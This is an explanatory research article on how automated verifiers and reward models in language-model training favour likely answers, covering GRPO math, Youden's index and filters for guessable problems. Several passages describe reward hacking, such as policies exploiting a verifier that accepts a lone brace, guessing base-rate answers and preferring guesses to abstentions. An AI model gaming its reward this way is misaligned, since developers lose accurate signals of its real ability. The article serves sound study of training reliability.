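# When automated verifiers approve high-prior answers instead of correct ones

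## What it means for a verifier to approve the likely answer

A verifier is an automatic system that decides whether a language model's output counts as correct. Developers use verifiers to score benchmarks, pick the best of several candidate answers, and train models. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the model learns to produce rewarded outputs more often. Human graders could not keep up with the volume. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, describes a training run that produced over 100 million responses in four weeks.

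Some verifiers approve an answer because it is usually right for questions of that kind. If "no" is the correct answer to 90% of a set of yes/no questions, a verifier that accepts every "no" and rejects every "yes" judges answers correctly on 90% of the questions. It would also accept "no" from a model that had not been given the question, and it would reject the right answer to each of the other 10%.

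The base rate of an answer is the share of questions of a given kind on which that answer is correct. A high-prior answer is one that looks likely from the kind of question alone, such as "no" in this example or a famous name in a question about football. High-prior answers are often correct, so a verifier that relies on them is usually right, and the fault is easy to miss.

### Verifiers and the training loop

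The simplest verifier is an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer, which is treated as correct. For mathematics, Reflection had its model write the final answer inside a box and compared the contents with the reference using SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. Fixed rules like these are brittle and can fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

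An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. It usually receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict, though some judges work without a reference. A reward model instead gives the response a single numerical score. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), it is typically a language model whose text output is replaced by this score. *BiasReducer* (2026) mentions two uses for the score, selecting the highest-scoring of several responses and providing the reward in training.

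A fact-checker takes a claim and a set of sentences, usually from retrieved documents, and labels the claim. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the common labels "support", "refute" and "not enough info", and requires the system to name the sentences that justify its choice. Developers often chain verifiers. For web-search questions, Reflection first looked for an exact match, gave zero to overlong answers, and sent only the rest to a judge.

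Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker's verdict as the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1, which paired such rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the GRPO loop in four steps. The policy, meaning the model under training, answers the same prompt several times. The verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

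$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) derive the advantage for all-or-nothing rewards in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. If the verifier accepts $n^+$ responses in a group and rejects $n^-$, each accepted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. A lone accepted response among 16 gets $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87, while each of eight accepted responses among 16 gets 1. Because the formula depends only on these counts, a lucky guess and a careful derivation in the same group get the same advantage if the verifier accepts both.

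### Three ways to approve the likely answer

An exact checker can reward the likely answer without making an error if one answer is much more common than the others in its answer key. If "no" is correct for nine questions in ten, a policy that always writes "no" is rewarded on 90% of questions, and each rewarded answer matches the key. Wang and colleagues separate the policy's success rate into reasoning and guessing. If the policy reaches the right answer by reasoning with probability $p_r$, and otherwise guesses it with probability $p_g$, it succeeds with probability $p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$. Suppose it can work out a fifth of the questions and guesses "no" on the rest, where "no" is right nine times in ten. Its success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and reasoning accounts for only about 22% of its rewards.

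For this reason, Reflection removed yes/no questions from its mathematics and science training pool, along with questions whose reference answer was unusually common there, such as 0, 1 or π. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models a flawed argument that reaches the right option as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for that option. Unequal class labels can cause the same problem. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a GRPO variant without class balancing over-predicted the majority class on MIMIC, a set of clinical records.

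Learned verifiers have a different problem, because they carry parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training rather than from the prompt. When the two conflict, the verdict can follow the training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with different entities and submitted candidates that matched the replacements. The instructions made the right verdict trivial, yet judges often rejected the matching candidate. In a control where the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This makes a general failure to follow instructions an unlikely explanation and points to the judge's parametric knowledge.

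Lee and colleagues note that facts change after a model's training and that some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose. In those cases the familiar answer is wrong, and the reference is meant to override it. One could still defend the judge here, since most of the swapped references were false.

Deng and colleagues found similar behaviour in fact-checking systems. When they deleted the sentences a system had cited for its verdict and ran the same claim again, it often returned the same verdict, citing an irrelevant sentence or none at all. *OffsetBias* (2024) uses an older term, "familiar knowledge bias", for a related tendency in judges to favour commonly known facts over responses that follow the instruction precisely.

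The remaining route, test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *TTRL*), needs no reference answer. The policy answers an unlabelled question many times, and a short program finds the modal answer, the most common one among those samples. Each response that matches it earns 1 and the others earn 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for this reward and the RLVR reward. A response $y$ earns 1 under RLVR if $\text{ans}(y) = a$, where $a$ is the true answer, and 1 under majority-vote reward if $\text{ans}(y) = \hat{a}_{\text{mv}}$, where $\hat{a}_{\text{mv}}$ is the modal answer.

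The prior here is the policy's own. Suppose that six of ten responses give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20, and that 15 is correct. The six responses that give 12 receive the reward, and the three correct ones receive nothing. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a wrong majority answer's share of the vote grows from round to round.

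### When the evidence points the other way

A learned verifier does not have to reason badly to approve the likely answer. Return to the questions on which "no" is right nine times in ten. Before the verifier looks at a particular question, the odds are nine to one for "no". It then finds evidence that is five times as probable if the answer is "yes" as it is if the answer is "no". Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

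$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{9}{5}$$

The odds are still nine to five for "no", a probability of 9/14, or about 64%. If the policy submits "no", the verifier approves it, even though all the evidence specific to this question counts against that answer. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, because over many such cases "no" is correct 64% of the time. It rejects "no" only when the evidence for "yes" is stronger than nine to one.

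Suppose there are 1,000 of these questions, 900 with the answer "no" and 100 with the answer "yes". The evidence points to the true answer five times in six, so its strength is five to one in either direction. It will point to "yes" on 150 of the 900 and on about 83 of the 100. The calibrated verifier still answers "no" on all of these, and on all the others, so the evidence never changes a verdict. This verifier is right on 90% of the questions. One that ignored the base rate and followed only the evidence would be right on 83%.

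The calibrated verifier is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a single best guess, but it is useless as a source of reward on these questions because it approves "no" whether or not "no" is true. Part of the problem is the forced yes-or-no verdict. A verifier that reported its probability instead would score "no" at 98% when the evidence supported it and 64% when it did not, so the reward would distinguish the two cases. But "no" would still outscore "yes" on every question, which would push training toward "no".

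The example also favors the verifier by assuming that its prior matches the true base rate. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". A verifier with such a bias can require far more evidence than the questions warrant before giving the opposite answer.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the fault

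Two rates describe a verifier better than accuracy does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

is Youden's index, a statistic with a long history in diagnostic testing. Rad and colleagues use it to measure the signal in a reward: 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and a negative value for one that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones.

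Accuracy weights a judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers by how common each kind is in the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how this misleads people who choose between judges. On 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the rest, for a J (the sum of the two rates minus one) of 0.61. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%, for a J of 0.49, yet it had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%. A judge that called every response safe would have had a higher accuracy than either, 91.7%, with a J of zero.

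J can also mislead when it pools different answers. Suppose someone submits both "yes" and "no" to each of the 1,000 questions above. The calibrated verifier accepts 900 of the 1,000 correct answers and 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones, so its pooled J is 0.80, which looks like a strong signal. But it accepts every "no", right or wrong, so J for that answer alone is zero.

| | Calibrated verifier, using the base rate | Verifier that follows the evidence alone |
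|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% |
| J, both answers pooled | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| J, answer "no" only | 0 | 0.67 |

The fault is visible only in the last row. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* guards against the same problem by computing accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", and reporting the lower of the two. The calibrated verifier scores zero by that measure.

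Averaging over questions causes similar trouble with majority-vote reward. In the example with ten responses, the TPR is zero and the FPR is six in seven, so J is about −0.86. When the modal answer is correct and the samples include at least one wrong answer, J is exactly 1. Averaging these values gives a J that describes neither kind of question. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies overly lenient program tests, likewise calls averages "the wrong resolution" for checking a reward.

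For an exact checker with a lopsided key, J depends on what counts as correct. If only the final answer matters, J is 1 and nothing appears wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The checker accepts nine in ten guesses of "no", and by that standard each acceptance is an error, so J falls to 0.1 even if the checker accepts every properly reasoned answer.

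### Errors that resemble it

Judges and reward models have other known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reviews evidence that judges prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own outputs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models also favor certain formatting, such as exclamation marks. These biases concern a response's appearance, position or author. A tester can separate them from a preference for likely answers by changing one thing at a time. If padding the same answer changes the verdict, the verifier is responding to length. If the tester changes the question so that the answer is no longer right, and the verdict stays the same, the verifier is responding to the answer's familiarity.

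The bias most similar to a preference for likely answers is a preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work showing that judges' apparent preference for their own writing is a preference for wording they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Predictable wording can still express an unlikely answer, so the two preferences can favour different responses.

Accepting empty or meaningless responses is another separate error. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted a lone opening brace as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, and one purpose-trained verifier accepted it on 63% of them. A prior over answers does not explain this, because a brace is not a likely answer to any problem. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reveal this error either. This verifier scored 0.979 on them, against 0.933 for the model it came from,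 yet policies learned to exploit it in all three training runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one.

Submitting the same string to every question can show whether a verifier accepts empty responses or high-prior answers. If the string is an empty response, such as a brace, every acceptance is an error. If the string is "no" and "no" is correct for nine in ten questions, even a perfect verifier should accept it nine times in ten, so the acceptance rate means little until the questions where "no" is wrong are counted separately.

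## How a preference for likely answers changes what a model learns, in theory

Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO that when a verifier's errors are random, its J determines the direction in which training moves the policy. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct. The errors caused by a preference for likely answers are not random in this sense, because they recur on the same kinds of answers. However, one can still apply the result to each kind of question separately.

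### Random errors and the learning signal

Take a single prompt and let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. Correct responses earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the average gap in advantage $J/\sigma$. Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the change in $p$ during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2, \qquad \sigma(p)^2 = q(1-q), \qquad q = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

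Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive while $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If $J$ is zero, the policy only drifts by chance. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

The equation has the same end point for any positive J, so random errors slow training but don't change final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier. The squared term slows learning when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong, and stops it when the policy is always right or always wrong. A correct answer that the policy never produces therefore cannot gain probability.

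Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 problems with eight responses per prompt. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of these at random to produce a chosen J. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

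| J | Wrong programs accepted (FPR) | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J in every row. Even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although Rad and colleagues suspect that a length limit contributed. A failing policy may write longer responses, and the training software gives zero to any that exceed the limit, which lowers J further. The runs were too short to show whether a policy with a noisy verifier eventually catches up.

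In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the damage. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas suggest that false negatives should do more damage, because the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct answer and only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

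The equation for early training fits the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 in the setting with only false positives and 0.19 in the setting with only false negatives. Because the equation divides by $\sigma$, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. The real gap should be smaller, because the equation assumes very large groups. With eight responses per prompt, about 73% of groups in the setting with only false negatives would contain no accepted response, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

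Gupta and Joshi add that scaling by J is exact only for algorithms that subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so J determines the direction of the update but not its full size.

### How a good average hides a reversed signal

Suppose that 90% of the questions in a training set have the usual answer for their kind, and that J is 0.85 on these. On the other 10% the usual answer is wrong. The verifier accepts it there 60% of the time and accepts the right answer only 40% of the time, so J is −0.2. The average is

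$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.745,$$

which is higher than the J of 0.7 that took Qwen2.5-3B most of the way to its best result. On the unusual questions, however, training moves the policy towards the error.

Overall accuracy may not reveal this. A policy might start with 60% accuracy on the usual questions and 30% on the unusual ones, or 57% overall. If training continues to the end points of the equation, the policy reaches 100% on the usual questions and zero on the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy rises to 90%, so a developer who looks only at that number would think the run had succeeded.

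This calculation assumes that training on one question does not affect the others. In a real network, all questions share the same parameters, which sometimes helps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that J was −1 on those and 1 on the rest. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. If the reversed questions had nothing in common, the policy had no simple rule for failing on them while succeeding on the others. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong, even though the average J was 0.4.

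Questions with unusual answers are different because one simple rule, giving the usual answer, earns reward on most of them and is also correct on the other 90% of questions. Sharing parameters is therefore more likely to spread the error than to cancel it. How far the error spreads depends on whether the policy can distinguish the two kinds of question, which the equation does not determine.

J can also change sign during training. The value of −0.2 compares the right answer with one particular wrong answer, but early on a policy may give many other wrong answers that the verifier nearly always rejects. Suppose that on an unusual question the policy gives the usual answer 20% of the time, the right answer 20%, and other errors 60%, and that the verifier accepts 5% of those other errors. The verifier then accepts about 19% of all wrong answers and 40% of right ones, so J is about 0.21 and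 the right answer gains probability at first.

But the usual answer gains faster, and the assorted errors disappear. Once the usual answer makes up more than about 64% of the wrong answers, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. J is now negative and the right answer starts to decline, although the verifier has not changed. A measurement of J on this question before training would have been positive. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that vary over time in their equations but held them fixed in the experiment.

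### The tilted policy

Many training runs add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the policy, $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

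$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The best policy has a known formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define the distribution $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

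The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the starting model with each response reweighted, or tilted, by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Now let the reward include a preference for likely responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model it as true quality $Q(y)$ plus a multiple $\alpha$ of the log-probability under the starting model:

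$$r(y) = Q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the extra term into a power of $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers have equal quality, their final split depends only on their starting probabilities and the exponent. Suppose the starting model gives one 60% and the other 40%, and $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, so the exponent is 5. The more likely answer ends up with $0.6^5/(0.6^5+0.4^5)$, or 88%. A reward without the bias would leave the split at 60/40.

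When the rarer answer is correct and the likelier one wrong, quality pulls against the power. Write $c$ for the correct answer and $w$ for the wrong one. Taking logarithms of their ratio under $\pi^*$ shows that the correct answer becomes the more probable one only if

$$Q(c) - Q(w) > (\alpha + \beta)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(w)}{\pi_0(c)}.$$

Let a correct answer have quality 1 and a wrong one 0, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. After training, the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one if the wrong one was initially less than $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Without the bias, the limit would be $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Weakening the penalty by moving $\beta$ toward zero raises the unbiased limit indefinitely, but with $\alpha = 0.4$ the limit never exceeds $e^{2.5}$, about 12. A correct answer that starts 20 times less likely than a wrong one therefore remains less likely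 at any setting of $\beta$.

The derivation assumes that the verifier and the policy have the same prior. A judge from a different model family has its own prior, $v(y)$, and the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,v(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\,e^{Q(y)/\beta}$. Training then moves the policy toward the judge's prior instead of sharpening the policy's own. For example, if the policy starts at 60/40 and the judge's prior is 40/60, with the same $\alpha/\beta$ of 4, the policy's probability for the answer with the higher judge prior rises from 40% to 77%.

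A reward that rises with the logarithm of probability also poorly describes a verifier that only accepts or rejects. J is simpler to use for that kind of verifier. On a given question, the right answer's average reward is J higher than the wrong answer's, so the tilt multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. On the unusual questions above, where J is −0.2, the tilt with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies those odds by 0.135, and a policy that started at 30% accuracy ends at about 5%.

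A stronger penalty limits both the damage and the benefit. At $\beta = 1$, accuracy on the unusual questions falls only from 30% to 26%, but accuracy on the usual ones rises only from 60% to 78%, compared with nearly 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their equation of motion. With a penalty, the policy settles short of total collapse, but if J is negative, it always ends up worse than it started.

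### Estimates of the bias from human ratings

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They tested whether the response to which a base model (one without preference training) assigned the higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference in their rewards.

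The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one a standard deviation below. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

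They also checked five smaller base models against four preference data sets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias because it did not match the responses for correctness, and a good base model may assign higher probability to better answers. One of the four data sets, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

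A more serious problem with applying these estimates to the formula for the tilted policy is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token response, the average is a hundredth of the total. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula as written gives an exponent of 6.7. If the reward depends on the average instead, the exponent is 3.85 for a two-token answer but only 1.057 for a 100-token response, which is hardly any sharpening. The estimates are therefore evidence of a preference for typical text, but they do not justify a large exponent for long responses.

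Responses with equal correctness ratings can also differ in quality. If clearer or more complete responses are more predictable, part of the estimated bias is a preference for better writing. The estimate also comes from people's ratings of whole responses, and $\alpha$ may be much larger, or zero, for an LLM judge that checks a final answer against a reference.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the bias is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving much the same output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are instead more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data set. Its experiments do not contradict the formula, because they concern supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples without a reward. They do show that one cannot tell whether a reward is biased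 just from how varied a model's outputs are.

### Concentration without a biased verifier

A policy can also narrow when the verifier is perfect. Dymetman proves that, without a penalty, rewards of 1 and 0 do not determine a single best policy. A policy that always gives the same correct response earns an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability over every correct response.

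A KL penalty determines which policy the model learns. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the tilted policy converges to the starting model restricted to accepted responses, and calls this the filtered model. If the starting model gives accepted responses a total probability of $A_1$, the filtered model divides each of their probabilities by $A_1$ and sets all the others to zero. Two correct answers whose probabilities start in the ratio 60 to 40 therefore keep that ratio. The sharpening in the previous formula thus comes from the bias in the reward, not from the KL penalty.

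The same theorem applies to a verifier that makes mistakes, because the proof depends only on which responses the verifier accepts. Suppose a policy starts with a familiar wrong answer at 60%, the right answer at 15%, and other wrong answers, which the verifier rejects, at 25%. If the verifier always accepts both the familiar answer and the right one, the filtered model gives them 80% and 20%. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but the familiar wrong answer gains 20. If the verifier accepted only the right answer, accuracy would approach 100%.

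Dymetman's formulas also show why the familiar error is easy to reach. The KL divergence between the filtered model and the starting model is $-\log A_1$, which in this example is 0.29 for the lenient verifier and 1.90 for the correct one. The policy needs to change only slightly to satisfy a verifier that accepts what the policy already tends to write.

These results assume the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which requires the right probability at every branching point of every response. Always giving the same accepted response is much easier. Dymetman argues that when the penalty is weak, a small gain in the acceptance rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors policies that concentrate on a few accepted outputs. Dymetman supports this argument with a small example but calls it "not a formal guarantee".

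The example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the 9 of 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The policy generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. A policy of the same type could have come much closer to the filtered model. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance from the filtered model was about 0.67 for the policy trained under a very weak penalty and 0.37 for the best policy of this type.

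Collapse can occur even when the policy can represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman used such a policy, and gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed under a weak penalty. The collapse was much less severe when training started from a solution found with a moderate penalty, so the path that training takes matters as well as the optimum.

Rad and colleagues also find that probability concentrates on one answer during training. In their equations for several correct answers without a KL penalty, it concentrates on the correct answer that was most probable at the start. If J is negative, the equations run in reverse and probability concentrates on the most probable wrong answer. The authors assume that the verifier accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. A verifier that prefers likely answers accepts the most probable wrong answer at a higher rate than the others, which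 would make probability concentrate on it faster.

A shift towards likely answers during training does not prove that the verifier is biased, because a correct verifier also makes the policy concentrate on likely answers that are right. Familiar wrong answers become more probable only if the verifier accepts them.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

The policy could also write "I don't know" instead of answering, but right-or-wrong grading gives it no reason to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for any grader that awards only 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. An answer's expected score is the probability that it is correct, so any answer with some chance of being correct scores better in expectation than abstaining. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be correct, however unsure the model is.

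The argument originally concerned evaluations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade this way, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among them. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also argues that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guesses. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, because they only set incentives. In RLVR the incentive affects behavior much more directly, since the score is the reward.

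GRPO creates a large difference between the advantages of a correct guess and an abstention. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses to a prompt say "I don't know" and the remaining one guesses correctly. As the only accepted response, the guess has an advantage of 3.87, while each abstention has one of −0.26. If the guess is wrong, all 16 responses earn zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Since a wrong guess earns the same reward as an abstention, the occasional correct guess determines what the policy learns.

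A KL penalty slows this change but seldom prevents it. For example, a policy might face a set of questions that it cannot tell apart, on which one particular answer is correct 30% of the time. It starts by abstaining on half of them and giving that answer on the other half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the initial odds of guessing by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, about 20, so it guesses 95% of the time even though the guess is wrong on most of the questions.

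A lenient verifier strengthens the incentive. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an answer with a 10% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.36, and an answer that is certainly wrong gets 0.30. The model maximizes its reward by giving the answer the verifier is most likely to accept, which may not be the one most likely to be correct.

The proof depends on abstentions scoring zero. It fails if the verifier mistakenly accepts "I don't know", or if the designer gives partial credit for uncertainty or penalizes wrong answers. The proof identifies the best response but doesn't show that training will find it. For example, a policy that always abstains never learns to guess, because it produces no guesses for the verifier to reward.

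The proof also shows that when the policy guesses on questions it cannot tell apart, it should learn to guess the answer with the highest base rate, such as "no" under the lopsided answer key.

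## Exact answer checkers and questions that can be guessed

In the earlier example, "no" is the right answer to 90% of the yes/no questions. Assume the checker compares each answer with the key and never makes a mistake. A policy that guesses "no" 90% of the time, matching the base rate, is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. A policy that always answers "no" is right on 90%, which is also better than a policy that works out every question and is 85% accurate on both those where the answer is "yes" and those where it is "no".

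| Policy | Accuracy where "no" is right | Accuracy where "yes" is right | Average reward | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "no" 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Always says "no" | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Solves each question, 85% right | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two accuracies to its left. The solver scores far higher on it than the two guessers, which score the same as a coin toss. But training maximizes the average reward, so it favors the constant answer.

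A policy with the solver's skill would even gain by ignoring its own work. Like the calibrated verifier, it does best to say "no" unless its evidence for "yes" is stronger than nine to one, and working that is right 85% of the time gives only about 5.7 to one. Real policies are surer of some questions than of others, which weakens this effect. If the solver were certain of half the questions and 70% accurate on the rest, it would do best to answer the first half from its working and say "no" to the others, earning 0.95 with a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

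GRPO does not offset the skew. In a group that contains both answers, changing the key from "no" to "yes" reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If the policy cannot tell the questions apart, nine groups push it toward "no" for every one that pushes equally hard toward "yes". Once it says "no" 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no "yes" and so provide no learning signal, even where "yes" is correct.

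A policy that could tell the questions apart may still pass through this stage. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyzes a small mathematical model trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The model has two contexts, each with its own best action. When the contexts are equally common, the policy learns a rule that depends entirely on the context. When one is more common, a general preference for its action can override the evidence in the other context for a long time, even though a policy that used the context would earn more reward. This collapse is temporary in the model, but a real training run may end before the policy recovers.

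### Guessable answers in mathematics problems

Mathematics problems with free-form answers can also be guessed, though they look safer than yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by answer form and found that 55.95% had answers from a limited range. They also calculated how often a blind guess within each range would be right. The last column below extends this to eight independent guesses.

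| Form of the answer | Share of problems | One guess is right | At least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% | 32% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% | 4% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% | 8% |
| Item from a listed set | 0.62% | 20.00% | 83% |

A blind guess is right about 1.5% of the time, averaged over all the problems, so the figure of 55.95% overstates the risk from guessing. But a language model can do better than guess blindly, because it can learn that 2 is a more common answer than −7 and use the wording of a problem to narrow the range.

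Multiple-choice questions are much easier to guess. Suppose a policy can solve a fifth of a set of four-option questions by reasoning and picks at random on the rest. On average, it guesses a quarter of the remaining 80% correctly, which is 20% of the set, so it earns as many rewards from guessing as from reasoning.

### Filters for guessable problems

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi team first dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its reinforcement learning data. It then prompted a model to guess the answers to the remaining questions without any reasoning steps, and removed each question the model got right within eight attempts. The team did this because some hard problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through an incorrect argument. It reported that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the easily exploited questions.

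The guessing test cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a problem that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, so it removes some easy but sound questions. It would also backfire on an unbalanced set of yes/no questions. Within eight attempts, a model that guessed "no" nine times in ten would guess correctly on almost every "no" question but only 57% of the "yes" questions, and the test would remove those it guessed correctly. Nearly all the remaining questions would have the answer "yes", so a policy could earn nearly full reward by always answering "yes". Dropping all yes/no questions avoids this problem.

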